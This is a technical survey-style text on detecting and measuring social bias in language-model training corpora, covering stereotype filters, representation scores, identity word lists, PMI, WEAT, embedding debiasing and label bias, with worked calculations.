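All the detectors did worse on real text. ALBERT-V2's performance dropped the most, and its good result on StereoSet means little because its training data included StereoSet. The strength score did not help on the simple sentences but raised accuracy on the realistic ones by 11 percentage points.

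The two-step filter's accuracy of 79.9% is only slightly higher than a program would get by never flagging anything. Human annotators found stereotypes in only 31 of the 134 sentences, so such a program would have been right about the other 103, an accuracy of 76.9%. The filter got about four more sentences right.

Macro F1 is a fairer measure. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that are stereotypes, with recall, the share of stereotypes that the detector flags. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for stereotypes and for other sentences, so the rarer class counts equally. A program that never flagged anything would score about 43%. The filter scored 72.0%, so it does find stereotypes, whereas Llama Guard's accuracy came mostly from sentences it did not flag.

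The accuracy figures for this sample don't carry over to the corpus as a whole, because disputed sentences are far more common in the sample. Stereotypes are so rare in ordinary text that a random sample of this size would have contained hardly any. Görge and colleagues therefore ran four models on 10,000 random sentences. Two of the models used an early version of the filter's own first pass. The researchers picked 30 sentences that no model had flagged, 30 each flagged by one, two or three models, and 20 flagged by all four, then dropped six unclear ones.

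The threshold of 0.69 was the best one for these same sentences, which inflates the result. In a second check, on 150 sentences about age that the first pass had flagged, the best threshold was 0.63 and macro F1 was only 60.1%. That test was harder because it excluded all the sentences the first pass had correctly ignored.

On the full corpus, the first pass flagged 36,681 of the 555,767 sentences that mentioned a gender, age group or religion. Applying a threshold of 0.626 to the strength score reduced these to 15,645, or 2.8% of the 555,767. Some of the remaining sentences are plainly mistakes. "He's a muslim somali immigrant" scored 0.72, although it merely describes someone, and a summary of a psychology study about women's relationships also scored 0.72. Görge and colleagues accept the high rate of false positives because removing too much doesn't defeat their aim of removing stereotypes,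 although it also removes harmless text about the groups concerned.

### Stereotypes in different cultures

Newer and larger models make the same kind of mistake. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on statements from SHADES, a dataset that records where in the world people recognise a statement as a stereotype. The models had to decide whether a statement was a recognised stereotype in the United States, the Netherlands or China. A claim that Mexicans are lazy, for example, counts as one in the United States but not in the other two countries.

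The models far too often classified statements as recognised stereotypes when they weren't. Given English prompts about the United States, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the statements that aren't recognised stereotypes there. Mistral 7B did best of the four models, rejecting 21%, and its rate rose to 42% when the prompt was in Chinese. GPT-5.2 was tested with reasoning switched off, so it may do better with it on.

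Spliethöver and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models flag stereotypes too readily. In the American test with English prompts, a version of Llama without the usual instruction training did better than the standard one. But in the Dutch and Chinese tests, versions without it did worse, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

Every statement in SHADES is a stereotype somewhere, so these errors matter less to someone cleaning a corpus for worldwide use than to a developer who wants to know which stereotypes readers in one country will recognise.

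### What a sentence-level detector misses

Görge and colleagues give the example "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers." The first sentence names the group, but the belief about it is in the second, which contains no identity term, so the filter never passes that sentence to the model. The model does receive the preceding sentence as context, but this doesn't help when the filter has already removed the sentence that expresses the belief.

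The same happens when a writer uses an insult for women that isn't on the list of identity terms. The filter can also miss ordinary wording. The list for old people includes "geezer", "pensioner" and "elderly" but not "old", presumably because "old" also describes things like cars and houses. Of the six invented sentences at the start, the filter would examine only the ones about the pensioners and the geezer. It would skip the only explicit stereotype, "Old people can't learn new software".

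Negation causes the opposite error. "It's a myth that women can't drive in the rain" contains the same group and belief as the stereotype it rejects. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid left negation and irony out of their indicators to keep the judgements as objective as possible, so the score cannot directly reflect the writer's disagreement.

It isn't obvious whether a sentence that quotes a stereotype should count as harmful. A newspaper may quote a politician's stereotype to criticise it. The annotators of the Small Heap sentences counted quoted stereotypes as stereotypes, reasoning that repeating one can spread it. Someone who wanted to keep critical journalism in a corpus would count the same sentences as false positives.

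Hartmann and colleagues want future toxicity detectors to take account of who is speaking, who is being targeted and what was said before. This would help with quotations and reclaimed slurs. It would also mean collecting more personal data, often about the people already most affected by abuse. Text from the web also often lacks this context.

If a corpus never mentions a group, reading more context around a sentence wouldn't reveal that erasure. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) checks for erasure in model output by comparing how often models mention different groups. The same comparison works on a corpus, but it requires counting mentions across all the sentences.

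## Which groups, topics, periods and languages a corpus contains

Anyone who wants to know whether a corpus neglects a group has to count something and compare the result with a reference, meaning the figure that would count as unbiased. Six of the dataset-level biases in Görge and colleagues' list concern what a corpus contains, and they differ in both the count and the reference:

| Type | What to count | What to compare it with |
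|---|---|---|
| Representation bias | Mentions of each social group | Equal shares for all groups |
| Population bias | Mentions of each group, or texts by its members | The groups' shares of a target population |
| Coverage bias | Text about each topic or entity | Equal attention, or an outside list of what the corpus should cover |
| Content production bias | Spelling, vocabulary, grammar and structure | The same features in text by other groups of writers |
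| Temporal bias | Text from each period | The period in which people will use the system |
| Language bias | Text in each language or variety | Equal shares, or numbers of speakers |

Only the first two references come directly from Görge and colleagues. They define the other four types without a formula, so the last four rows give the comparisons their definitions suggest.

### The demographic representation score

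The demographic representation score comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which applies it to model output. Görge and colleagues apply it to corpora. A program searches the text for identity terms and counts them for each of M groups. If nᵢ is the count for group i and N is the total for all groups, the score is

DR = ½ × Σ |nᵢ/N − 1/M|

Here nᵢ/N is the group's observed share and 1/M is an equal share. The sum is halved because it counts every surplus twice, once as an excess in one group and once as a shortfall in others. The score is therefore the fraction of terms that would have to switch groups to make all the shares equal.

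Görge and colleagues calculated it for Small Heap, which contains 50 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). They found 235,461 female terms and 592,243 male ones, or 28.4% and 71.6% of the total:

½ × (|0.284 − 0.5| + |0.716 − 0.5|) = 0.216

Evening out the male and female totals would mean changing about 178,000 male terms into female ones, and swapping terms is a common remedy. The score counts words, not people, so a long biography that contains "he" two hundred times adds two hundred to the male total.

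For religion the corpus has 16,725 Christian terms, 5,416 Muslim, 4,227 Jewish, 724 Hindu and 377 Buddhist. An equal share is now 20%, and the shares are 60.9%, 19.7%, 15.4%, 2.6% and 1.4%:

½ × (0.409 + 0.003 + 0.046 + 0.174 + 0.186) = 0.409

Christianity is the only religion above 20%, so the score equals its excess over that level. The score does not show how the other four religions divide the remainder. If someone replaced all 377 Buddhist terms with Hindu ones, the corpus would contain no Buddhist terms, but the score would still be 0.409. Görge and colleagues recommend reading the score together with the counts.

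### Scores for different numbers of groups

It is tempting to conclude that Small Heap is almost twice as biased on religion as on gender, but the two scores have different maximums. The worst case is a corpus that mentions only one group. That group's share exceeds an equal share by 1 − 1/M, and each of the other M − 1 groups falls short by 1/M, so the score is

½ × [(1 − 1/M) + (M − 1) × 1/M] = 1 − 1/M

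*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* correctly gives this maximum as 0.5 for two groups and two thirds for three. Görge and colleagues give it as 1/M for M groups, which is right for two groups but too low for more. For three age groups, their formula gives a limit of 0.333, but their own counts of 42,281 young, 6,977 middle-aged and 12,101 old terms give a score of 0.356. For five religions, the formula gives 0.2, less than half the actual score.

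*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, divides the same distance by 1 − 1/M, so that every score runs from 0 to 1. Doing this for Small Heap changes the ranking:

| Attribute | Groups | Score | Maximum | Score divided by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.216 | 0.500 | 0.43 |
| Age | 3 | 0.356 | 0.667 | 0.53 |
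| Religion | 5 | 0.409 | 0.800 | 0.51 |

Religion had the highest raw score, but age has the highest rescaled score. Even the rescaled scores are only roughly comparable. A corpus that never mentions one of two genders scores 1, while a corpus that never mentions one of five religions but treats the other four equally scores only 0.25. The people left out of the second corpus might not consider their omission four times less serious.

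### Equal shares or population shares

Görge and colleagues note that some imbalances may be acceptable or even necessary, for example to reflect the size of a population. Replacing 1/M in the formula with each group's share of the population turns the score into a measure of population bias.

A corpus can be free of both biases only if all M groups are the same size in the population, because its shares would have to equal both 1/M and the population shares. For gender, the conflict is negligible. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compares a dataset that is exactly half male with a population that it puts at 51.2% male, and finds almost no bias.

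Religion is different. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), 28.8% of the world's people were Christians in 2020, 25.6% Muslims, 14.9% Hindus, 4.1% Buddhists and 0.2% Jews. The last column below rescales these figures so that the five religions add up to 100%:

| Religion | Share of terms in Small Heap | Equal share | Share of the five religions' followers |
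|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 60.9% | 20% | 39.1% |
| Islam | 19.7% | 20% | 34.8% |
| Judaism | 15.4% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Hinduism | 2.6% | 20% | 20.2% |
| Buddhism | 1.4% | 20% | 5.6% |

Judaism has less than an equal share of the mentions, but about fifty times its share of the world's population. Islam has almost exactly an equal share, but little more than half its population share. Measured against the world's population, Small Heap scores 0.37. A corpus with equal shares would score 0.34, so removing all the representation bias would barely reduce the population bias.

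The choice of population matters just as much. Pew Research Center estimates that the United States was 64.0% Christian and 29.7% unaffiliated in 2020, so Christians made up at least 91% of Americans who belonged to one of the five religions. By that standard Small Heap, with 61%, mentions Christianity too rarely. The comparison figure also changes over time, as the United States was 78.3% Christian in 2010. Neither calculation includes people without a religion, who are 24.2% of the world's population.

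The best argument for population shares is that they describe the people a system will serve, which is also how the EU's AI Act judges whether data is representative. The argument for equal shares is that a model needs enough examples of each group, which even a faithful random sample doesn't provide for a small minority, as Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, point out. If Small Heap's 27,469 religious terms matched the world's population, only about 75 of them would refer to Jews. (Shahbazi and colleagues use "representation bias" in the same sense as Suresh and Guttag.)

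*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) chooses equal shares for another reason, to make under-represented groups visible and counteract historical biases. This is a reasonable goal for fiction but would be a strange one for a corpus of news from a country with hardly any Buddhists.

The choice of reference distribution sometimes depends on which statistics are available. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* uses population shares where it has them and equal shares for age, ability and body type, for which it considers the statistics unreliable. Its "representativeness bias" therefore means a departure from population shares for gender but from equal shares for age.

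### How researchers choose identity terms

Every count described so far depends on a list of words. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. The lists came from psychology, dictionaries, census data, crowd workers, the corpus under study or the researchers' judgement, and seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work. Some lists contained the stereotypes they were meant to detect. One "female" list included "nanny" and "socialite", and a list of words for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled".

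To test whether the choice of list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know if reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies. They measured how close several published "female" lists were to unpleasant words in embeddings trained on each kind of review. The two genres looked alike with some lists and differed widely with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list she used. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the software from scratch and reproduced most of the results. These experiments concern associations between words, but simple counts are at least as vulnerable to a bad list, since they include only matches with it.

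Görge and colleagues built their word lists by asking GPT-4.1 fifteen times for 300 words per group and dropping words that never occurred in a reference corpus. One member of the team then checked the leading candidates against six criteria. A word had to name the group or a member of it, be spelled correctly and belong to only one group, and it could not be a stereotypical association, a personal name or a compound such as "male developer". The check removed "parent" from the middle-aged list because parents can be almost any age, and "European" from the Christian list because the word is only associated with Christians. For gender, 142 pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt" remained.

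They then tested whether the lists were long enough by calculating the score with only the most frequent word for each group, then adding the next most frequent words one at a time. Once the gender lists had 30 words, each further step changed the score by less than 0.00001. The scores for age and religion also levelled off. A few very common words such as "he" and "she" make up most of the count, so rarer ones hardly affect the score.

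The lists for different groups also vary in length, from 18 words for Buddhism to 75 for Islam. Görge and colleagues deliberately don't correct for this, because English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists and they want the count to reflect that. Dividing each religion's count by the length of its list would lower the score only slightly, to 0.39, but would put Judaism ahead of Islam. For age, cutting all three lists to 19 words changed the score by less than 0.01.

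The convergence test shows that adding rare words makes little difference, but it can't detect a common word that should not be on the list. The middle-aged list contains "middle", which also matches "in the middle of the night". The male list has "prior", the head of a monastery, and the young list has "minor". The Jewish list includes "cohen" and "levi", which are common surnames, despite the rule against names. Such words can be frequent enough to enter the calculation in its first few steps, and the score settles on a value that includes the error. If half of the 6,977 middle-aged terms were false matches, the corrected score for age would be 0.40 instead of 0.36. Reading a few dozen random matches for each of the most frequent words would be an easy way to find such errors.

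### Text about a group and text by its members

Searching for identity terms finds only text about a group, even with a perfect list of terms. To count text *by* a group, researchers need information about the authors, which web pages rarely include, or have to infer the authors' group from the language. Content production bias concerns how text differs depending on who wrote it.

The available sources strongly determine whose writing a corpus contains, as the corpus for the Dutch language model GPT-NL shows. Its developers wanted text that anyone could lawfully use to train a model, even a commercial one, which ruled out most of the web. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* that the result has about 36 billion tokens of Dutch. Four collections of council, government and parliamentary documents provide 57% of these, court rulings another 6%, and ordinary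 web pages about 0.1%. Most of the Dutch text therefore comes from officials, politicians and judges, whichever groups it discusses.

The developers added YouTube transcripts, which make up 17% of the Dutch tokens, partly to include a wider range of authors. The speakers used English or Spanish, and a translation program produced the Dutch, so the transcripts add new people and subjects but no examples of how Dutch people talk. The software that identifies Dutch text can also give dialect a low score and discard it. Van Oort and colleagues inspected samples and adjusted the thresholds for each collection to limit such losses.

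### Topics and periods

The same figures also show coverage bias. The corpus has 14.1 billion Dutch tokens of municipal council documents and 0.03 billion of school materials, a ratio of 470 to 1. That ratio clearly does not reflect what matters to Dutch people, but the right one is hard to determine because topics have no equivalent of a census. Giving every topic equal weight also makes little sense, since the result would depend on whether "sport" counted as one topic or fifty.

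Temporal bias is easier to measure if the texts have dates. The works that the GPT-NL team obtained from Dutch archives are all at least 100 years old, and many are decades older. The English part of the corpus is weighted even more heavily towards old text. Three collections of public-domain text, most of it old enough for copyright to have expired, supply 157 of its 207 billion tokens. Old texts also reflect the attitudes of their time. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the archives contain a lot of harmful content, which they kept because it documents Dutch history.

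They also acknowledge that the corpus has little recent information about the world. This matters less for GPT-NL's intended purpose, which is to interpret documents that a user or a database supplies, than it would for a model expected to answer questions about recent events unaided. The developers also trained GPT-NL on about 25 billion further Dutch tokens, from news publishers and other partners, that are not in the public corpus. An audit of the public corpus alone would therefore overestimate the temporal bias in the model's training data.

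### American English as the default

Language bias usually means that English is overrepresented at the expense of other languages. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite figures that put English at 50–60% of web content, but about 93% of GPT-3's training data and 90% of Llama 2's. Even the GPT-NL corpus, "Dutch-first" according to its title, has nearly six times as much English as Dutch.

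Nayeem and Rafiei's own study looks inside English. They compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms, some of which differ in spelling and others in the word itself. For each pair they calculated the American share in a corpus:

P = (American count) / (American count + British count)

American forms were more common than British ones in each of six corpora used in pre-training. The American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books, and the American share of vocabulary ranged from 61% in Wikipedia to 75% in the books. Spelling is probably the clearer evidence, since a British word such as "flat" has other meanings in American text.

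A list of pairs misses differences in grammar and phrasing, so Nayeem and Rafiei also built DiAlign. This tool breaks a text into strings of two to five words and looks up how often each string occurs in American and in British books. On 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC, it identified the variety correctly 93% of the time. It classified between 72% and 80% of the text in the six corpora as American.

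American forms also dominated 21 datasets that developers use after pre-training to teach models to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Of the 28.9 million matches in these datasets, 76% were American.

The same preference appeared in finished models. Nayeem and Rafiei tested nine tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and most broke British forms into more pieces. For vocabulary, the difference was between 13% and 19%. They also gave ten models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and had equal numbers of tokens. All ten assigned the British version a lower probability.

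Finally, Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten chatbots and similar models to answer questions in about 50 words. When the prompt asked for English, DiAlign classified 66% to 79% of each model's answers as American. When it asked for British English, that fell to between 30% and 70%. StableLM 2, from a British developer, was one of the least responsive models. Its American share on one set of questions fell only from 74% to 70%. Its tokenizer splits all the test words the same way GPT-4's does. Nayeem and Rafiei did not train models on corpora with different mixtures of English, so their results don't show how much of the preference for American English in the answers comes from the training data.

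Nayeem and Rafiei describe American English as over-represented, and their statistical test compares the corpora with an even split between American and British English. Comparing them with population shares could give a different answer. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so if only those two countries counted, a proportionate corpus would be about 83% American, and most of the six corpora would have too little American spelling. But schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia also follow largely British conventions, as Nayeem and Rafiei point out, and counting those countries' readers and writers would make the proportionate American share far lower.

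## Associations between words and social groups

Two corpora can mention women equally often but use different words around those mentions. Three of the dataset-level biases that Görge and colleagues list concern these surrounding words: implicit stereotypes, which link a group to an attribute; lexical bias, which links a group to a whole topic; and embedding bias, which appears in vectors trained on the text.

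### A corpus of nurses and engineers

Consider an invented corpus of 100 sentences, each about one person with one job:

| | Female | Male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Engineers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

A typical sentence is "She works as a nurse on the children's ward", which a sentence-level detector has no reason to flag.

Whether 18 female nurses are a lot depends on how many women the corpus contains. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

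PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of sentences that contain both x and y, while p(x) and p(y) are the shares that contain each. If gender and job were unrelated, 26% of the 20 nurses would be women, or about five. There are 18, which is 3.46 times as many:

PMI(female, nurse) = log₂ [0.18 / (0.26 × 0.20)] = log₂(0.9 / 0.26) = 1.79

The shorter fraction compares the share of women among nurses, 90%, with their share of the whole corpus, 26%. A PMI of zero means no association, and each additional unit means a doubling. Only 10% of the engineers are women, so the value for them is negative:

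PMI(female, engineer) = log₂(0.1 / 0.26) = −1.38

For men, the PMI values are −2.89 with "nurse" and 0.28 with "engineer". Nurses are 90% female and engineers are 90% male, but women have a PMI of 1.79 with "nurse", much higher than men's with "engineer". This is because men already make up 74% of the corpus, so 90% is not far above what chance would produce. A PMI value therefore depends partly on how common the group is.

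Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, subtract the value for one group from the value for the other. The overall frequency of the word cancels out, leaving

PMI(nurse, female) − PMI(nurse, male) = log [ p(nurse | female) / p(nurse | male) ]

In the invented corpus, 18 of the 26 women (69%) and 2 of the 74 men (2.7%) are nurses, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 25.6. The researchers found a smaller ratio in English Wikipedia, where "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to occur near female words such as "she" as near male ones. Replacing "nurse" with a list of words such as "wedding", "parents" and "children" would make the formula a measure of lexical bias.

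Counts also come with a margin of error. Valentini and colleagues approximate the ratio by an odds ratio, which for the invented corpus is (18/8) / (2/72) = 81. The approximation is poor here, because it requires the word to be rare and a fifth of these sentences are about nurses, but the calculation shows how uncertain small counts are. The standard error of the logarithm is

√(1/18 + 1/8 + 1/2 + 1/72) = 0.83

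which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 415. Most of this uncertainty comes from there being only two male nurses. A hundred sentences are enough to establish that the association exists, but not how strong it is.

### How embeddings absorb the counts

An embedding algorithm can learn to associate nurses with women solely from which words appear near each other in text. GloVe, one of the best-known algorithms, counts how often each word occurs within a few words of every other word. It then compresses this enormous table of counts into a vector of perhaps 300 numbers per word, so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors.

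Skip-gram, another common algorithm, learns its vectors by predicting a word's neighbours. It produces one set of vectors for words and another for their contexts, and Valentini and colleagues point out that multiplying the two gives something close to a smoothed table of PMI values. If "nurse" often appears near "she", training encodes that association along with the word's other patterns of use.

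Embeddings also pick up indirect associations. Suppose many of the nurse sentences contain "ward", and someone adds a few sentences in which "midwife" occurs with "ward" but never with a pronoun. The count for "midwife" and "she" is zero, but the two words may still get similar vectors because both occur with "ward". This helps with rare words and synonyms, for which direct counts are often too small. But a researcher who finds "midwife" near "she" can't tell from the embeddings whether any sentence contains both words.

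### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the standard measure of embedding bias, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It adapts a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, in which people pair words as quickly as they can. Most people pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with pleasant words. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

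The test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

with the means taken over all the words a in A and b in B. The effect size compares the two target lists:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

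Suppose X is "engineer" and "mechanic", Y is "nurse" and "midwife", A is a list of male words and B is a list of female words. If the four target words have scores of 0.20, 0.10, −0.10 and −0.20, the mean is 0.15 for X and −0.15 for Y, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.158. The effect size is 0.30 / 0.158 = 1.90, close to the maximum of 2. A permutation test then shuffles the target words between X and Y many times to see how often chance produces a difference this large.

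Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors that others had trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They replicated every implicit association they tested, including these:

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.41 |
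| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts | Male and female words | 1.06 |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.21 |

In each row, the target named first was more closely associated with the first attribute. The vectors also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, a similar score for closeness to female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in the occupation who were women. An association in the vectors can therefore reflect prejudice, the labour market or both, and the test can't separate them.

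Caliskan and colleagues cite earlier work in which raw co-occurrence counts gave much weaker results than embeddings. Valentini and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment on Wikipedia and got correlations of 0.71 for GloVe and skip-gram and 0.69 for PMI, which is calculated from co-occurrence counts. Simple counting seems to work about as well as embeddings, at least for this purpose.

The effect size is easy to misread because it only compares the two target lists. If all four scores in the example were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.90, even though the associations would be negligible. Adding 0.30 to every score would also leave d unchanged, although all four jobs would then be closer to the male words. *ML-EAT* (2024) shows that this problem affects the age result in the table. Both young and old people's names were closer to the pleasant words, and the young names were closer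 than the old ones, so the result does not mean that the vectors link old people's names with unpleasantness.

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT scores mix explicit and implicit bias. A sentence like "Nursing is women's work" and an ordinary sentence about a female nurse both shift the word vectors in the same direction, so a high score doesn't prove that the association is implicit.

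Measures based on distances between vectors dominated early research on bias in language models, from about 2013 to 2019. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers now use them less because they require access to a model's internal layers, which many developers don't provide, and because it is hard to know which layer of a large model to examine. Neither problem applies to auditing a corpus, because researchers can train a small set of word vectors on it, as social scientists still do to study texts.

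### When unequal frequency looks like a stereotype

Bias scores computed from word embeddings also depend on how common the words are. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues trained word vectors on English Wikipedia, where "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. They scored each word in the vocabulary by its average similarity to eight female words minus its average similarity to eight male words. Very common words tended to score as male, and with GloVe, rare words tended to score as female.

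This result could have arisen because common words really do occur in more male contexts on Wikipedia. To test this, the researchers shuffled all the words in the corpus at random, which destroyed every association but left each word as frequent as before. They did this five times and averaged the results. Words that occurred more than about 10,000 times still scored as clearly male. The difference in PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly towards men throughout and varied more for rare words.

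A word's vector probably encodes its frequency as well as its meaning, so a common word can end up near "he" partly because both are common. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) tested 78 combinations of algorithm and settings on shuffled text and found that, in every combination, the similarity between words depended on their frequency.

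They also tested how this affects measurements of bias. They deleted random Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word occurred only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" still occurred more than three million times. Random deletion makes "he" rarer without systematically changing the words around it, so a good measure of association should barely change. With GloVe, the ranking of words by gender association changed completely. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". Comparisons of "African" with "European" and of "rich" with "poor" had the same problem.

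Representation bias can therefore look like a stereotype. When someone balances a corpus by adding or removing sentences, a change in embedding scores may reflect the change in word frequency. The difference in PMI is safer for comparing the corpus before and after, if the words are common enough to give stable counts.

### Removing the gender direction

Some researchers have tried to remove the bias from the vectors instead of the text. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that word vectors completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They defined a gender direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", and measured a word's bias by the component of its vector along that direction. They then set this component to zero for words that are not gendered by definition. Afterwards, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he",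 and the vectors worked about as well as before on standard tests.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that this mostly hides the bias. Suppose, to simplify, that each vector had only three numbers, one for gender, one for hospitals and one for building sites:

| Word | Gender | Hospitals | Building sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| carer | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
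| engineer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Setting the gender column to zero leaves "nurse" next to "carer" and far from "engineer". A program that learns to reject carers could still reject nurses, and both decisions would mostly affect women.

Gonen and Goldberg tested whether this happens in real vectors. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original gender 99.9% of the time before the gender direction was removed and 92.5% of the time afterwards. Chance would give about 50%. The figure was 85.6% for a different method, which trains new vectors with most of the gender information in one removable number.

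Some of this clustering is harmless. The words with the strongest female bias included "mums" and "breastfeeding", which would be closely associated in any corpus. The results for jobs are more worrying. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each occupation's nearest neighbours had a male bias in the original vectors. After the gender direction was removed, this count still had a correlation of 0.61 with the occupation's original bias, compared with 0.75 before. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the original gender bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

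Researchers still use the technique on current language models. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, removed bias directions from the internal activations of ten models and tried three other kinds of intervention, two of which were not based on directions. Reducing one category of bias, such as gender, often made another worse or made the model less coherent.

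### Positive and negative descriptions

How often a word occurs near mentions of a group doesn't show whether the text describes the group favourably. Researchers use the term "regard" for the attitude that a text expresses towards a group, which can differ from the mood of the whole sentence. "Everyone mourned the kind Muslim doctor" is a sad sentence with positive regard.

In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured regard in a sample of more than three million English documents from Common Crawl. They searched for 97 keywords covering attributes such as race, religion and disability. Many of these keywords have other uses, so they used a small language model to distinguish references to people, such as "Asian visitors" or "blind people", from phrases such as "Asian cuisine" or "blind dates".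 Another small model labelled the regard towards the group in each remaining sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

The researchers first calculated how much more often a word w occurs in sentences about group a than in sentences about the average group of the same kind:

frequency bias = p(w | a) / average of p(w | a) over all groups

For "arab", the top words were mostly ones like "palestinian" and "israeli", which say little about stereotypes. They then added the regard label r and took the smaller of two ratios:

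score = min[ frequency bias, p(r | w, a) / average of p(r | w, a) over the three labels ]

A word now scores highly for negative regard only if it is unusually common near mentions of the group and the sentences containing both are unusually negative. The top negative words for "arab" included "terrorist" and "bomb", and the positive ones included "generosity" and "hospitality". These lists matched a published collection of stereotypes better than the lists based on frequency alone did.

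A score for negative regard can miss an association between a word and a group. In the invented corpus, the frequency bias of "nurse" for women is 0.692 / 0.360 = 1.92, but the score for negative regard is zero if all the sentences are neutral. The link between women and nursing can still affect which pronoun a model chooses, even if no sentence about women is unfavourable.

Among racial groups, white people had the largest share of negative sentences, at over 20%, and words such as "supremacist" and "racists" ranked near the top. Writers often mention whiteness only when race is the subject, so searching for "white" probably finds unusually many sentences about racism. The high share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the web is most hostile to white people.

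Udagawa and colleagues then removed negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative. The probability of "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19% of its previous level, and that of "terrorist" in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46%. A large drop was almost inevitable because the researchers had chosen words that occur mainly in negative sentences. The method kept a sentence saying that not every white person is racist, but it could discard a news report about three white men who made racist comments while assaulting someone. Removing such reports makes the counts more even but also removes accurate information about racist violence. The researchers did not train a language model on the filtered text.

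The regard labels are also less certain than the scores suggest. The small classifier learned from sentences labelled by Mixtral, a larger language model, and reached a macro F1 of 0.82 on a test set labelled by two versions of Mixtral. That figure measures how closely the classifier matches Mixtral's judgements, including any bias in what Mixtral counts as negative. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting judgements from a more diverse group of people or models.

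## Bias in labels

Label bias means systematic errors in labels, such as when annotators mark a friendly greeting as "rude" only when it is in another group's dialect. Random errors matter less. If annotators label 5% of polite messages as rude and the errors are spread evenly across dialects, a classifier trained on those labels becomes a little less accurate, but if nearly all the errors are in one dialect, it learns to treat that dialect as rude.

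### How labels go wrong

Some annotation instructions are hard to follow. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) gave American adults a definition of hate speech as language "that intends to attack the dignity of a group of people". Applying it means guessing a stranger's intentions from a single post. Of the 1,228 participants, 371 failed the checks of whether they understood the definition.

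Annotators also see little of the conversation. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) notes that the annotators of a widely used collection by Founta and colleagues saw the text of each tweet but not its author's profile or the messages before it. Garg and colleagues warn that knowing who is speaking can help an annotator recognize that a seemingly offensive word is friendly, but can also trigger prejudice against the speaker.

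Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study that compared annotators' labels with their views on race. Those with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate attacks on Black people as less toxic and African American English as more toxic, and both errors harmed Black people.

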